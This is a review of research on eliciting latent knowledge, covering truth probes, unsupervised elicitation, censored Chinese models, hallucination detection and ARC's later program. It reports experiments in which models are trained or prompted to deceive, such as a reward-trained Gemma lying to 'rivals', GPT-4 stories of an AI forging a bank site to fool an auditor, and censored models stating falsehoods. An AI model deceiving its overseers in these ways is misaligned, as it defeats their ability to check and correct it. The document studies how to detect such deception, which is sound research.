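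The training data include simple programs in which tampering cannot happen, so the measurements are always right, and complicated programs in which the measurements may be wrong. The fitting procedure uses the measurements but never the diamond's true location. The researchers score each detector by its AUROC for ranking programs with a real diamond above programs with faked measurements.

One of their techniques uses cases where tampering failed. If the hardness check detects a diamond but the description does not mention one, somebody has probably interfered. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish these inconsistent cases from the trusted ones, hoping it would also recognize tampering that falsified every measurement. The technique needs no label for where the diamond is, so an overseer could use it on programs they do not understand.

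Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault programs. In a second dataset of stories written by GPT-4, an AI with a profit target sometimes plans to deceive an auditor, for instance by forging the bank's website. The probe for inconsistent measurements did best on the stories but was far from perfect. Probes fitted only on trusted stories had AUROCs well below 0.5, so they tended to score successful fraud above real profit. Easy-to-hard generalization can therefore be systematically wrong even when every training label is right.

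A third dataset is closer to everyday work. The task is to judge whether a function that passes the listed tests is correct. No technique came close to matching a classifier trained on the hidden answers.

In all four datasets, the researchers created the tampering themselves instead of training an AI to tamper. The "truth" labels in the stories also came from GPT-4. Mallen and colleagues add that nobody had trained the correct answers into these models. A detector might therefore fail because the model had never worked out what happened, which would not count against the detector as a method for ELK.

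### From simple facts to harder ones

Researchers can also test easy-to-hard generalization on ordinary facts, with no tampering or trained errors. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports some of the more favorable results, since its probes carried over from simple statements to questions and document summaries. When one of these probes screened a model's answers, it accepted about 80% of them, and 64% of the accepted answers were correct.

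*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes fitted on simple facts transferred well to other simple facts but poorly to harder factual tasks, regardless of the prompt. Some of these tasks seem to require counting how many cities in a list belong to a country. A probe fitted directly on one such task had an AUROC of about 1.0, so the model did represent the answer, but in a different direction from the one the simple-fact probes used.

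In these experiments, "hard" can mean harder for the model, as with counting cities, but ELK concerns questions that are hard for the overseer and may be easy for the model. Few datasets separate the two kinds of difficulty. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses one that does, in which the task is to decide which of two blog posts a man wrote. The researchers chose this task because pretrained models are far better at it than people. The corpus records each blogger's gender, so the researchers can grade answers that a human judge would often get wrong. However, the model has no incentive to hide what it knows.

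### Letting the model label its own examples

The main method in that paper, internal coherence maximization, uses no outside labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues, in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Anthropic's summary of the work, describe it as a search for a set of labels that makes sense to the model as a whole. The search adds or changes one label at a time and mostly keeps changes that improve a score. One part of the score penalizes contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same math problem as correct. The other measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others:

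Σ log P(label of example i | example i, all other labelled examples).

Suppose the model gives each of three examples' labels a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other two. The log probabilities then sum to about −0.32. If changing one label made the pattern harder to follow and lowered all three probabilities to 0.5, the sum would fall to −2.08, and the search would usually reject the change. Once the search finds a good set of labels, the researchers fine-tune the model on them.

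Fine-tuning a model on its own labels worked as well as using the datasets' labels, and better than using crowdworkers' labels, on math solutions, common misconceptions and judgments of helpfulness. These are modest examples of what ELK is meant to achieve, since the model's labels worked better for training than those of its human supervisors.

The score favors any concept that is coherent to the model, whether or not it is the one the researchers want. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with a task designed to be impossible. They used pairs of poems and arbitrarily defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than chance, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem favored the sun. More worryingly, the method could find a coherent set of labels for something other than truth.

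### Three challenges for methods without hard labels

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual benchmarks are too easy for both unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods. In those benchmarks, truth is the most prominent feature, correct and incorrect examples are equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that each lack one of these properties.

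Every method could use a pretrained Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters, unlabelled examples of the hard task, and labelled examples of an easy one, which was to judge whether one number is larger than another. The methods included prompting, CCS and probes fitted on the easy task. The researchers also tested a method similar to internal coherence maximization, used in its place because it needs less compute, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples using its previous labels as a guide.

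| Challenge | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Another feature is more prominent than truth | Choose the correct math solution when a professor endorses one at random | Most methods lost over 10 percentage points |
| Another feature is more prominent than truth | Judge whether politicians' statements are accurate | Nearly all methods followed political leaning more closely than accuracy |
| Training examples are unbalanced | Detect malicious computer commands after training on sets that are 99% or 100% safe | No AUROC above 0.75, except 0.87 for the easy-task probe on the larger model |
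| Some questions have no answer | Score math solutions mixed with political opinions | Every method was too confident about the opinions |

The professor test is a more realistic version of Alice's opinions. Less prominent changes did less harm, with added punctuation in one solution mostly changing accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2. On the political statements, the prompt included an explicit request for factual accuracy, but only combinations of many probes avoided the trap. Those combinations were unreliable on a similar test, where methods meant to find sexually explicit comments tended to find toxic ones.

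Easy-to-hard generalization did best on the malicious commands. A probe trained only on number comparisons detected them with an AUROC of 0.87, and unbalanced training data could not affect it because it was not trained on any of the commands. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the same method reached only 0.67, while CCS reached about 0.75 with balanced data. An overseer without labels would not know which of these results to expect.

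For the last challenge, the researchers measured how much of the variation in scores came from the math solutions. A good method scores correct solutions high, incorrect ones low, and opinions in the middle. If the math scores were split evenly between 2 and −2 and every opinion scored 0, the math would account for all of the variation. If the opinions were also split between 2 and −2, it would account for half. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the math. Canavan and colleagues report in their summary for Anthropic that one prompting method came to treat all politically liberal answers as correct.

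No technique, including the combined methods, did well on all three challenges. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no labels to reveal mistakes. They also did not test models that deliberately interfere with elicitation.

### Censored models

Some released models withhold knowledge without any researcher having arranged it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies Chinese models that often refuse questions or state falsehoods about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models occasionally answer correctly, which suggests they know the facts and have learned to suppress them.

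The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used 10 of these to tune their methods and 90 to test them. To make the answer key, they sampled 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini, split the answers into separate facts, kept the facts that appeared at least three times and had another model verify them. This left more than 1,500 facts.

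Fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on general examples of honesty raised the share of facts about censored topics that it revealed over ten answers from 26% to 73%. None of the examples covered those topics, so the model must have known the facts already. This is stronger evidence of unstated knowledge than a probe's score, because the model stated the facts itself.

They then compared ways of detecting the false answers. They built probes from 306 pairs of identical statements, one following an instruction to be accurate and the other an instruction to give false information. They also showed the model its own answer as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate. The probes did nearly as well as this questioning on the smaller Qwen model, but worse on Qwen3-32B. The questioning came close to the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini, which does not share the censorship. The main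 advantage of the probes was that they needed little computation. The probes also relied to some extent on known answers, because the researchers chose the layer and the wording of the instructions partly by testing on the 10 tuning questions.

Larger training sets may produce better probes. *Telling FIBS* reused the 90 questions on six Chinese models, with probes trained on about 150,000 examples of honest and false statements. All four types of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. However, this test was easier because it kept only answers that a judge considered almost certainly false or almost certainly true. The models and the measure of success also differed, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the training data.

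The same paper includes a test that establishes what the model believes without an answer key. A model answers a multiple-choice question ten times, and the researchers keep the question only if all ten answers agree. They then give the model a hint pointing to another answer, and count the reply as deceptive if the model switches. In Qwen3.5-9B and larger models, the best probes detected the switch almost perfectly. Asking the model whether it would have given the same answer without the hint, and comparing the probabilities of its possible replies, was also nearly perfect.

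So in both tests, overseers could learn roughly as much by asking the model a follow-up question as by reading its activations. ELK is meant for models that would answer that question falsely too. The test on censored models is also limited because its answer key came from an American model, so a probe that tracked what a well-informed Western reader would believe could score just as well as one that tracked the model's own beliefs.

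### The ally and the rival

In Jayabahu's game, a model tells an ally the value of a secret bit and tells a rival the opposite. This lets researchers work out exactly why honest examples are not enough. The prompt states the bit and gives a code for the reply, such as K for 1 and L for 0. The letters change from trial to trial, so a probe cannot succeed by recognizing one letter.

| Listener | True bit | Prescribed answer |
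|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The columns for the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical in the ally rows, so fitting a probe to either one on ally trials produces the same weights. More ally data cannot show which of the two the probe has learned.

On rival trials, the columns for the true bit and the prescribed answer are opposites, so the probe's two AUROCs must add up to 1. Suppose the probe gives scores of 0.2 and 0.4 to two trials where the true bit is 1, and 0.3 and 0.9 to two where it is 0. Of the four pairs, only 0.4 against 0.3 ranks a true 1 above a true 0, so the AUROC for the true bit is 0.25. The labels swap for the prescribed answer, so the other three pairs are now the ones ranked correctly, and the AUROC is 0.75.

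Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for telling allies the truth and deceiving rivals, until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit across three training runs. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials had an AUROC of 1.000 in all three. The activations therefore still contained the truth, although the first result alone might suggest that the model had learned to hide or erase it.

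The reversal did not occur in two other models, which had learned to give every rival the same answer whatever the bit was. The ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on those models. As in the quirky models, results depended on the layer. In each model where the final-layer probe was reversed, an ally-fitted probe at some earlier layer ranked the rival trials perfectly.

Mixed fitting requires labelled lies, and an overseer who has never caught the model lying has none. The mixed probe also trained on about twice as many examples, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of separating the two labels.

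To test whether the successful probe was merely reading a copy of the bit stated in the prompt, Jayabahu tried prompts in which the model has to infer the bit. In one, queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, the mixed probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but with an inferred bit it was at chance up to layer 16 and later rose to 1.000. The delay suggests that the probe at later layers reads something the model has computed. But no model reliably deceived rivals about an inferred bit, so the test does not reproduce the main result under more realistic conditions.

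Even a perfect probe may detect information that has little effect on the model's answer. When Jayabahu shifted the reward-trained Gemma's activations along the mixed probe's direction, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. Later training can also make a probe less accurate, even when nobody trains the model to evade it.

### How a hallucination probe would do

None of these experiments tested whether a probe fitted on a model's ordinary factual mistakes could detect knowledge the model was withholding, so it is mostly unknown how well a standard hallucination probe would have scored. The test would not take many resources, because Casademunt and colleagues released their transcripts and the models are open. A researcher could fit a probe on Qwen3-32B's right and wrong answers to trivia questions and apply it to the censored answers.

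The closest available results come from probes fitted on true and false statements, and they vary widely. Such probes did well on quirky models, but those Ying and colleagues fitted on plain facts performed close to chance on sycophantic lies. A hallucination probe that detects missing knowledge would have a further disadvantage, because the censored models and the reward-trained Gemma know the answers.

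Hallucination researchers often choose the layer that does best on held-out questions of the same kind, but this offers little protection. In the quirky models, a supervised probe's performance on Alice's easy questions did not reliably predict its performance on Bob's hard ones. Al Zami and colleagues describe a similar problem with false denials of knowledge. A standard deception probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12 at layer 20. A probe trained the same way at the middle layer ranked the lies well, but still caught none of them at the threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies.

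A high score on these lies can mislead too, because checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without reading any activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore also compared replies with identical wording. Hallucination benchmarks could use a similar control, since a model may phrase a guess differently from an answer it knows.

Better tests will need models that are better at hiding what they know. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that a model built for such tests should withhold only answers its overseer would also fail to find, keep withholding them under pressure, and still know them. They find that earlier models meet these conditions only in part. If a few follow-up prompts bring out the answer, a method's success is little evidence that it would work on more capable models.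 A method may also fail because training has destroyed the knowledge, in which case the failure is little evidence against it.

Checking that a model still has the knowledge is difficult. *Did you lie?* warns that researchers who train models to lie often have not verified what those models believe, and that current tests may make detection look easier or harder than it is. A hallucination benchmark grades answers against the facts, so it does not need to establish what the model believes.

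## Whether the case of the better-informed model was abandoned

One charge against hallucination researchers is that they abandoned the case ELK is about, in which a model knows something its overseers cannot check. The charge has three possible meanings, which need different evidence. It could mean that the researchers once pursued that case and dropped it, that their success drew effort away from it, or that their talk of what models "know" made it look solved.

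### What probe papers from 2026 set out to do

Hallucination researchers can have abandoned the case of the better-informed model only if they once took it up, so this section starts with their stated aims. Bhandari and colleagues want probes that catch errors of factual recall on more than one dataset, and Mrykhin and Malykh want to flag unreliable answers while people are using a model. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, try to predict factual errors before the model starts to answer, by averaging the scores of probes at every layer. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, looks for the layer where true and false answers are easiest to separate, using models compressed to fit on a cheap graphics card.

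Two other papers treat an answer as a hallucination if a supplied text does not support it. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) does this for systems that look up documents before answering. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) trains probes to reproduce the verdicts of outside checkers, so the checkers aren't needed when the model is in use.

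| Paper | Who wrote the tested answers | Source of the labels | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and colleagues | The probed model | Approximate match with an answer key | TriviaQA, HaluEval, PopQA |
| Mrykhin and Malykh | The probed model, and other models in one test | Text and format matching | TriviaQA, GSM8K, MedQA |
| Guo and colleagues | The benchmark, except on TruthfulQA | The benchmark, or GPT-5.4 for TruthfulQA | HaluEval2, TrueFalse, HELM, TruthfulQA |
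| Aiersilan | The benchmark | The benchmark | TruthfulQA, HaluEval, FEVER, simple invented statements |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | Six other models | Human annotators | RAGTruth, HaluEval |
| Salehmohamed and colleagues | The probed model | Mainly another model acting as judge | SQuAD v2 |

None of the six papers gives ELK as its purpose, and none tests a model that misreports what it represents. Bhandari and colleagues cite CCS but not ARC's report on ELK. Salehmohamed and colleagues list CCS among the papers that "directly motivate" their work, because it showed that simple probes can recover signs of truth. Burns designed CCS for models that surpass their supervisors, but these researchers seem to have adopted it as a detection technique and abandoned the original problem.

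Some of these aims even conflict with ELK. Rathmayr and colleagues' annotators can read the same documents as the model, so they have what they need to judge its answer. Their probe also reads an "observer" model that did not write the answer, so it has no access to anything the writing model held back. Salehmohamed and colleagues want a probe that agrees with an outside judge, which an overseer trying to elicit the model's own knowledge would hope to avoid. On PopQA, Bhandari and colleagues' models often asked for clarification of ambiguous questions, and the automatic matching marked these requests as wrong answers. A probe fitted to such labels would learn to classify these reasonable requests as errors.

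A few of the results still matter for ELK. When Rathmayr and colleagues directly asked four observer models whether an answer contained unsupported claims, the AUROCs were 0.418 to 0.728. Linear probes on the same models reached 0.879 to 0.894. The gap looks like knowledge missing from the models' replies, but the probes were trained on 15,090 labelled answers, while the prompt contained no examples. The smallest model also almost never answered "Yes", so part of the gap may come from the prompt.

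Less encouragingly for ELK, Mrykhin and Malykh found, much as Obeso and colleagues had, that smaller models were generally worse at detecting errors in stronger models' answers. Mrykhin and Malykh's largest model was usually the best detector.

Six papers cannot represent a whole field, but earlier work fits the same pattern. Azaria and Mitchell were already concerned with confident factual errors in 2023. Most hallucination researchers had never taken up the case of the better-informed model, so they did not abandon it.

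*Probing the Geometry of Truth* comes closer to abandoning the case of the better-informed model. Its related-work section begins with ELK and identifies the main difficulty as finding patterns that still hold on questions people cannot verify. Yet it tests its probes, which it describes as promising for ELK, only on questions with known answers. In one useful check, probes fitted on a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the real model. The probes were therefore detecting something the model had learned, though it might have been popular belief rather than truth.

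Papers that start from ELK more often test a model that withholds something. *MechELK* uses quirky models alongside TruthfulQA. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) is about knowledge that a model won't reveal and cites both the quirky models and research on deliberate underperformance. The two literatures also share some materials. For example, Casademunt and colleagues used TruthfulQA to check their probes for censored models.

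### Why factual errors are easier to label

Hallucination researchers had a practical reason to stay with factual errors. They can mark a trivia answer wrong without knowing what happened inside the model, but to judge whether it was deceptive, they need to know what the model represented and why it gave that answer. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, a forum post about deception probes, argues that this difficulty makes the probes much less convenient than they seem, because developers can fit a probe without understanding the model but need that understanding to check whether the probe works.

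Researchers who want labelled examples of deception usually tell a model to deceive or train it to. The post objects that a probe may detect traces of the instruction. Researchers who train models instead must show that each one misbehaves for the intended reason. They also need honest models as a baseline for the probe's scores, and those models may write answers of a different length or style. The post accepts probes for tasks such as catching attempts to bypass safety rules, where the text alone is enough to judge the result.

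The objection is weaker for ELK than for deception in general. An overseer asking about the diamond needs the right answer and doesn't need to know the model's motive. Researchers can arrange tests in which they know that answer, as they did with faked measurements, censored history and secret bits, though they still have to show that the model represented the answer. The post allows that extensive behavioral tests may be good enough, and the honesty fine-tuning that got a censored model to state withheld facts was a test of this kind.

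### Whether effort moved away from ELK

Nobody appears to have measured whether hallucination research drew people or money away from ELK. The closest thing to evidence is that safety funders supported some of the researchers who built Obeso and colleagues' entity detector. Some safety money therefore went to hallucination detection, but it might not otherwise have gone to ELK.

ARC changed direction too early for hallucination probes to be the reason. Christiano and colleagues published their report in December 2021 and held a contest for solutions in early 2022. By November 2022, Christiano was writing about a different approach, mechanistic anomaly detection. Burns's essay on CCS appeared in December 2022, and Azaria and Mitchell's paper appeared in 2023.

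Mechanistic anomaly detection starts from an explanation of why a model does well in training. In the SmartVault, the predictor usually forecasts an image of a diamond because the diamond is there and the camera works. If it forecasts the same image for a new plan because someone has tampered with the camera, the usual explanation no longer applies and the detector raises an alarm. Nobody has to label the hard scene, but the overseers need an explanation precise enough for them to tell whether it covers a new case, and no one knows how to produce one for a large neural network.

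ARC therefore began to study what such an explanation would look like. Proofs are unrealistic to expect, so its researchers work with heuristic arguments. In these, they make reasonable assumptions, such as that two quantities are independent, until somebody points out a reason to think otherwise. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC's Michael Winer gives the example of a function that is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the others. The problem is to estimate its average over the numbers up to 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion.

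Suppose someone checks 1,000 of these numbers and the values add up to 40. There are two ways to estimate the average:

- **Sampling** assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones, so the estimate is 40 / 1,000 = 0.04.
- **A mechanistic estimate** treats each unchecked number as equally likely to be +1 or −1. Only the checked numbers move it away from zero, so it is 40 / 2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

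Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", but the usual rule is never to assume that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior. Easy-to-hard generalization relies on this assumption. ARC's later program thus tries to do without the step that makes probes doubtful for ELK. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* classes the program as work on the worst case, the standard that ARC set in 2021.

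The program has also moved far from reporters and diamonds. In 2025, ARC turned to the narrower goal of understanding a network's outputs better than is possible by random sampling. *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes this goal as more concrete than the earlier ones and more directly tied to useful applications. One of the best results so far is a method that estimates the average output of a simple network on random inputs with less computation than running the network on samples. ARC hopes eventually to estimate how often a powerful model would do something catastrophic, even if it never does so in testing, and to train the model to lower that estimate.

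Mechanistic anomaly detection is now an optional part of the plan and, in Winer's words, "mostly on the back burner". Winer reports that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, though many colleagues remain optimistic. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with ELK itself, which made sense to the visitor philosophically but was hard to translate into experiments on current models. So ARC now does much less direct work on ELK because the problem was hard to make precise, not because anyone thought hallucination researchers had solved it.

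Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026 and still describes a goal close to ELK. In *Returning to ARC*, he suggests that a good enough explanation could predict when a model's accuracy will fall, for example because it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives. He still thinks the attempt is worthwhile because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before then.

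Christiano complains that the safety community undervalues this kind of work, but lists only other kinds of alignment research as alternatives: shaping how models generalize, preventing malicious behavior and detecting misalignment. A commenter replied that most alignment work in practice is reinforcement learning on examples of good behavior. Neither Christiano nor the commenter mentions hallucination detection as a competitor. Other safety researchers also kept working on ELK after ARC changed course. They built the measurement-tampering datasets and quirky models in 2023, and several of the tests with censored or deceptive models in 2026.

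### What "knows" and "lying" referred to

The complaint about vocabulary has more support. In Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, the models only read true and false sentences, so no model lied. Bhandari and colleagues describe the method of Kadavath and colleagues' 2022 paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, as asking models whether their answers were true and reading off the probability of "True", which measures self-judgement.

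"Truthfulness" can also mean different things within one paper. Guo and colleagues use it on three of their benchmarks to mean that a statement in the prompt is true, and on TruthfulQA to mean that the answer the model is about to write will contain no factual error. A probe could do well on the three benchmarks by recognizing falsehoods and on TruthfulQA by recognizing difficult questions, neither of which requires the model to be honest.

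Aiersilan's title refers to hallucination, but the probes scored only answers supplied by the benchmarks. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000, while methods that compare several of a model's own answers never exceeded 0.541. Aiersilan explains that the comparison is uneven because variation among a model's own answers is weak evidence of whether an answer from another source is true. A reader who saw only the title and the scores could easily conclude that probes catch nearly all of a model's mistakes.

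*Probing the Geometry of Truth* describes an ideal probe as one that can detect whether the model "believes" a text, but it trains its probes on factual labels. This makes it harder to distinguish an honest report from a correct one.

Such language probably made probes sound more relevant to ELK than the experiments justified, but there is little sign that it convinced researchers the problem was solved. Some later disputed that idea in their titles. Levinstein and Herrmann called their reply *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, and Cheang and colleagues wrote in their subtitle that internal states mainly reflect recall "rather than truthfulness". Bhandari and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Haller and others, *LLM Knowledge Is Brittle*, on how paraphrases and typos can disrupt truth probes.

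The clearest case of inflated expectations involved CCS, a paper whose researchers cared about ELK and whose audience was the alignment community. On the forum LessWrong, a reviewer of Burns's essay judged the paper's results somewhat overstated, and a commenter thought many people had dramatically overrated them. The reviewer suspected that most of the method's success came from the contrast pairs rather than the consistency requirement, because other unsupervised methods did about as well on the same pairs. But doubts surfaced quickly, and LessWrong's index of posts on ELK lists one titled *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge* only 12 days after Burns's essay.

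The same reviewer credited the paper with trying something simple that many people expected to fail. The reviewer was hopeful about average-case ELK and doubtful about the worst case, and both views have held up fairly well. The doubts arose because the reviewer suspected that a language model may have no single direction that represents truth, and in later experiments the direction that worked did often vary with the task and the layer.
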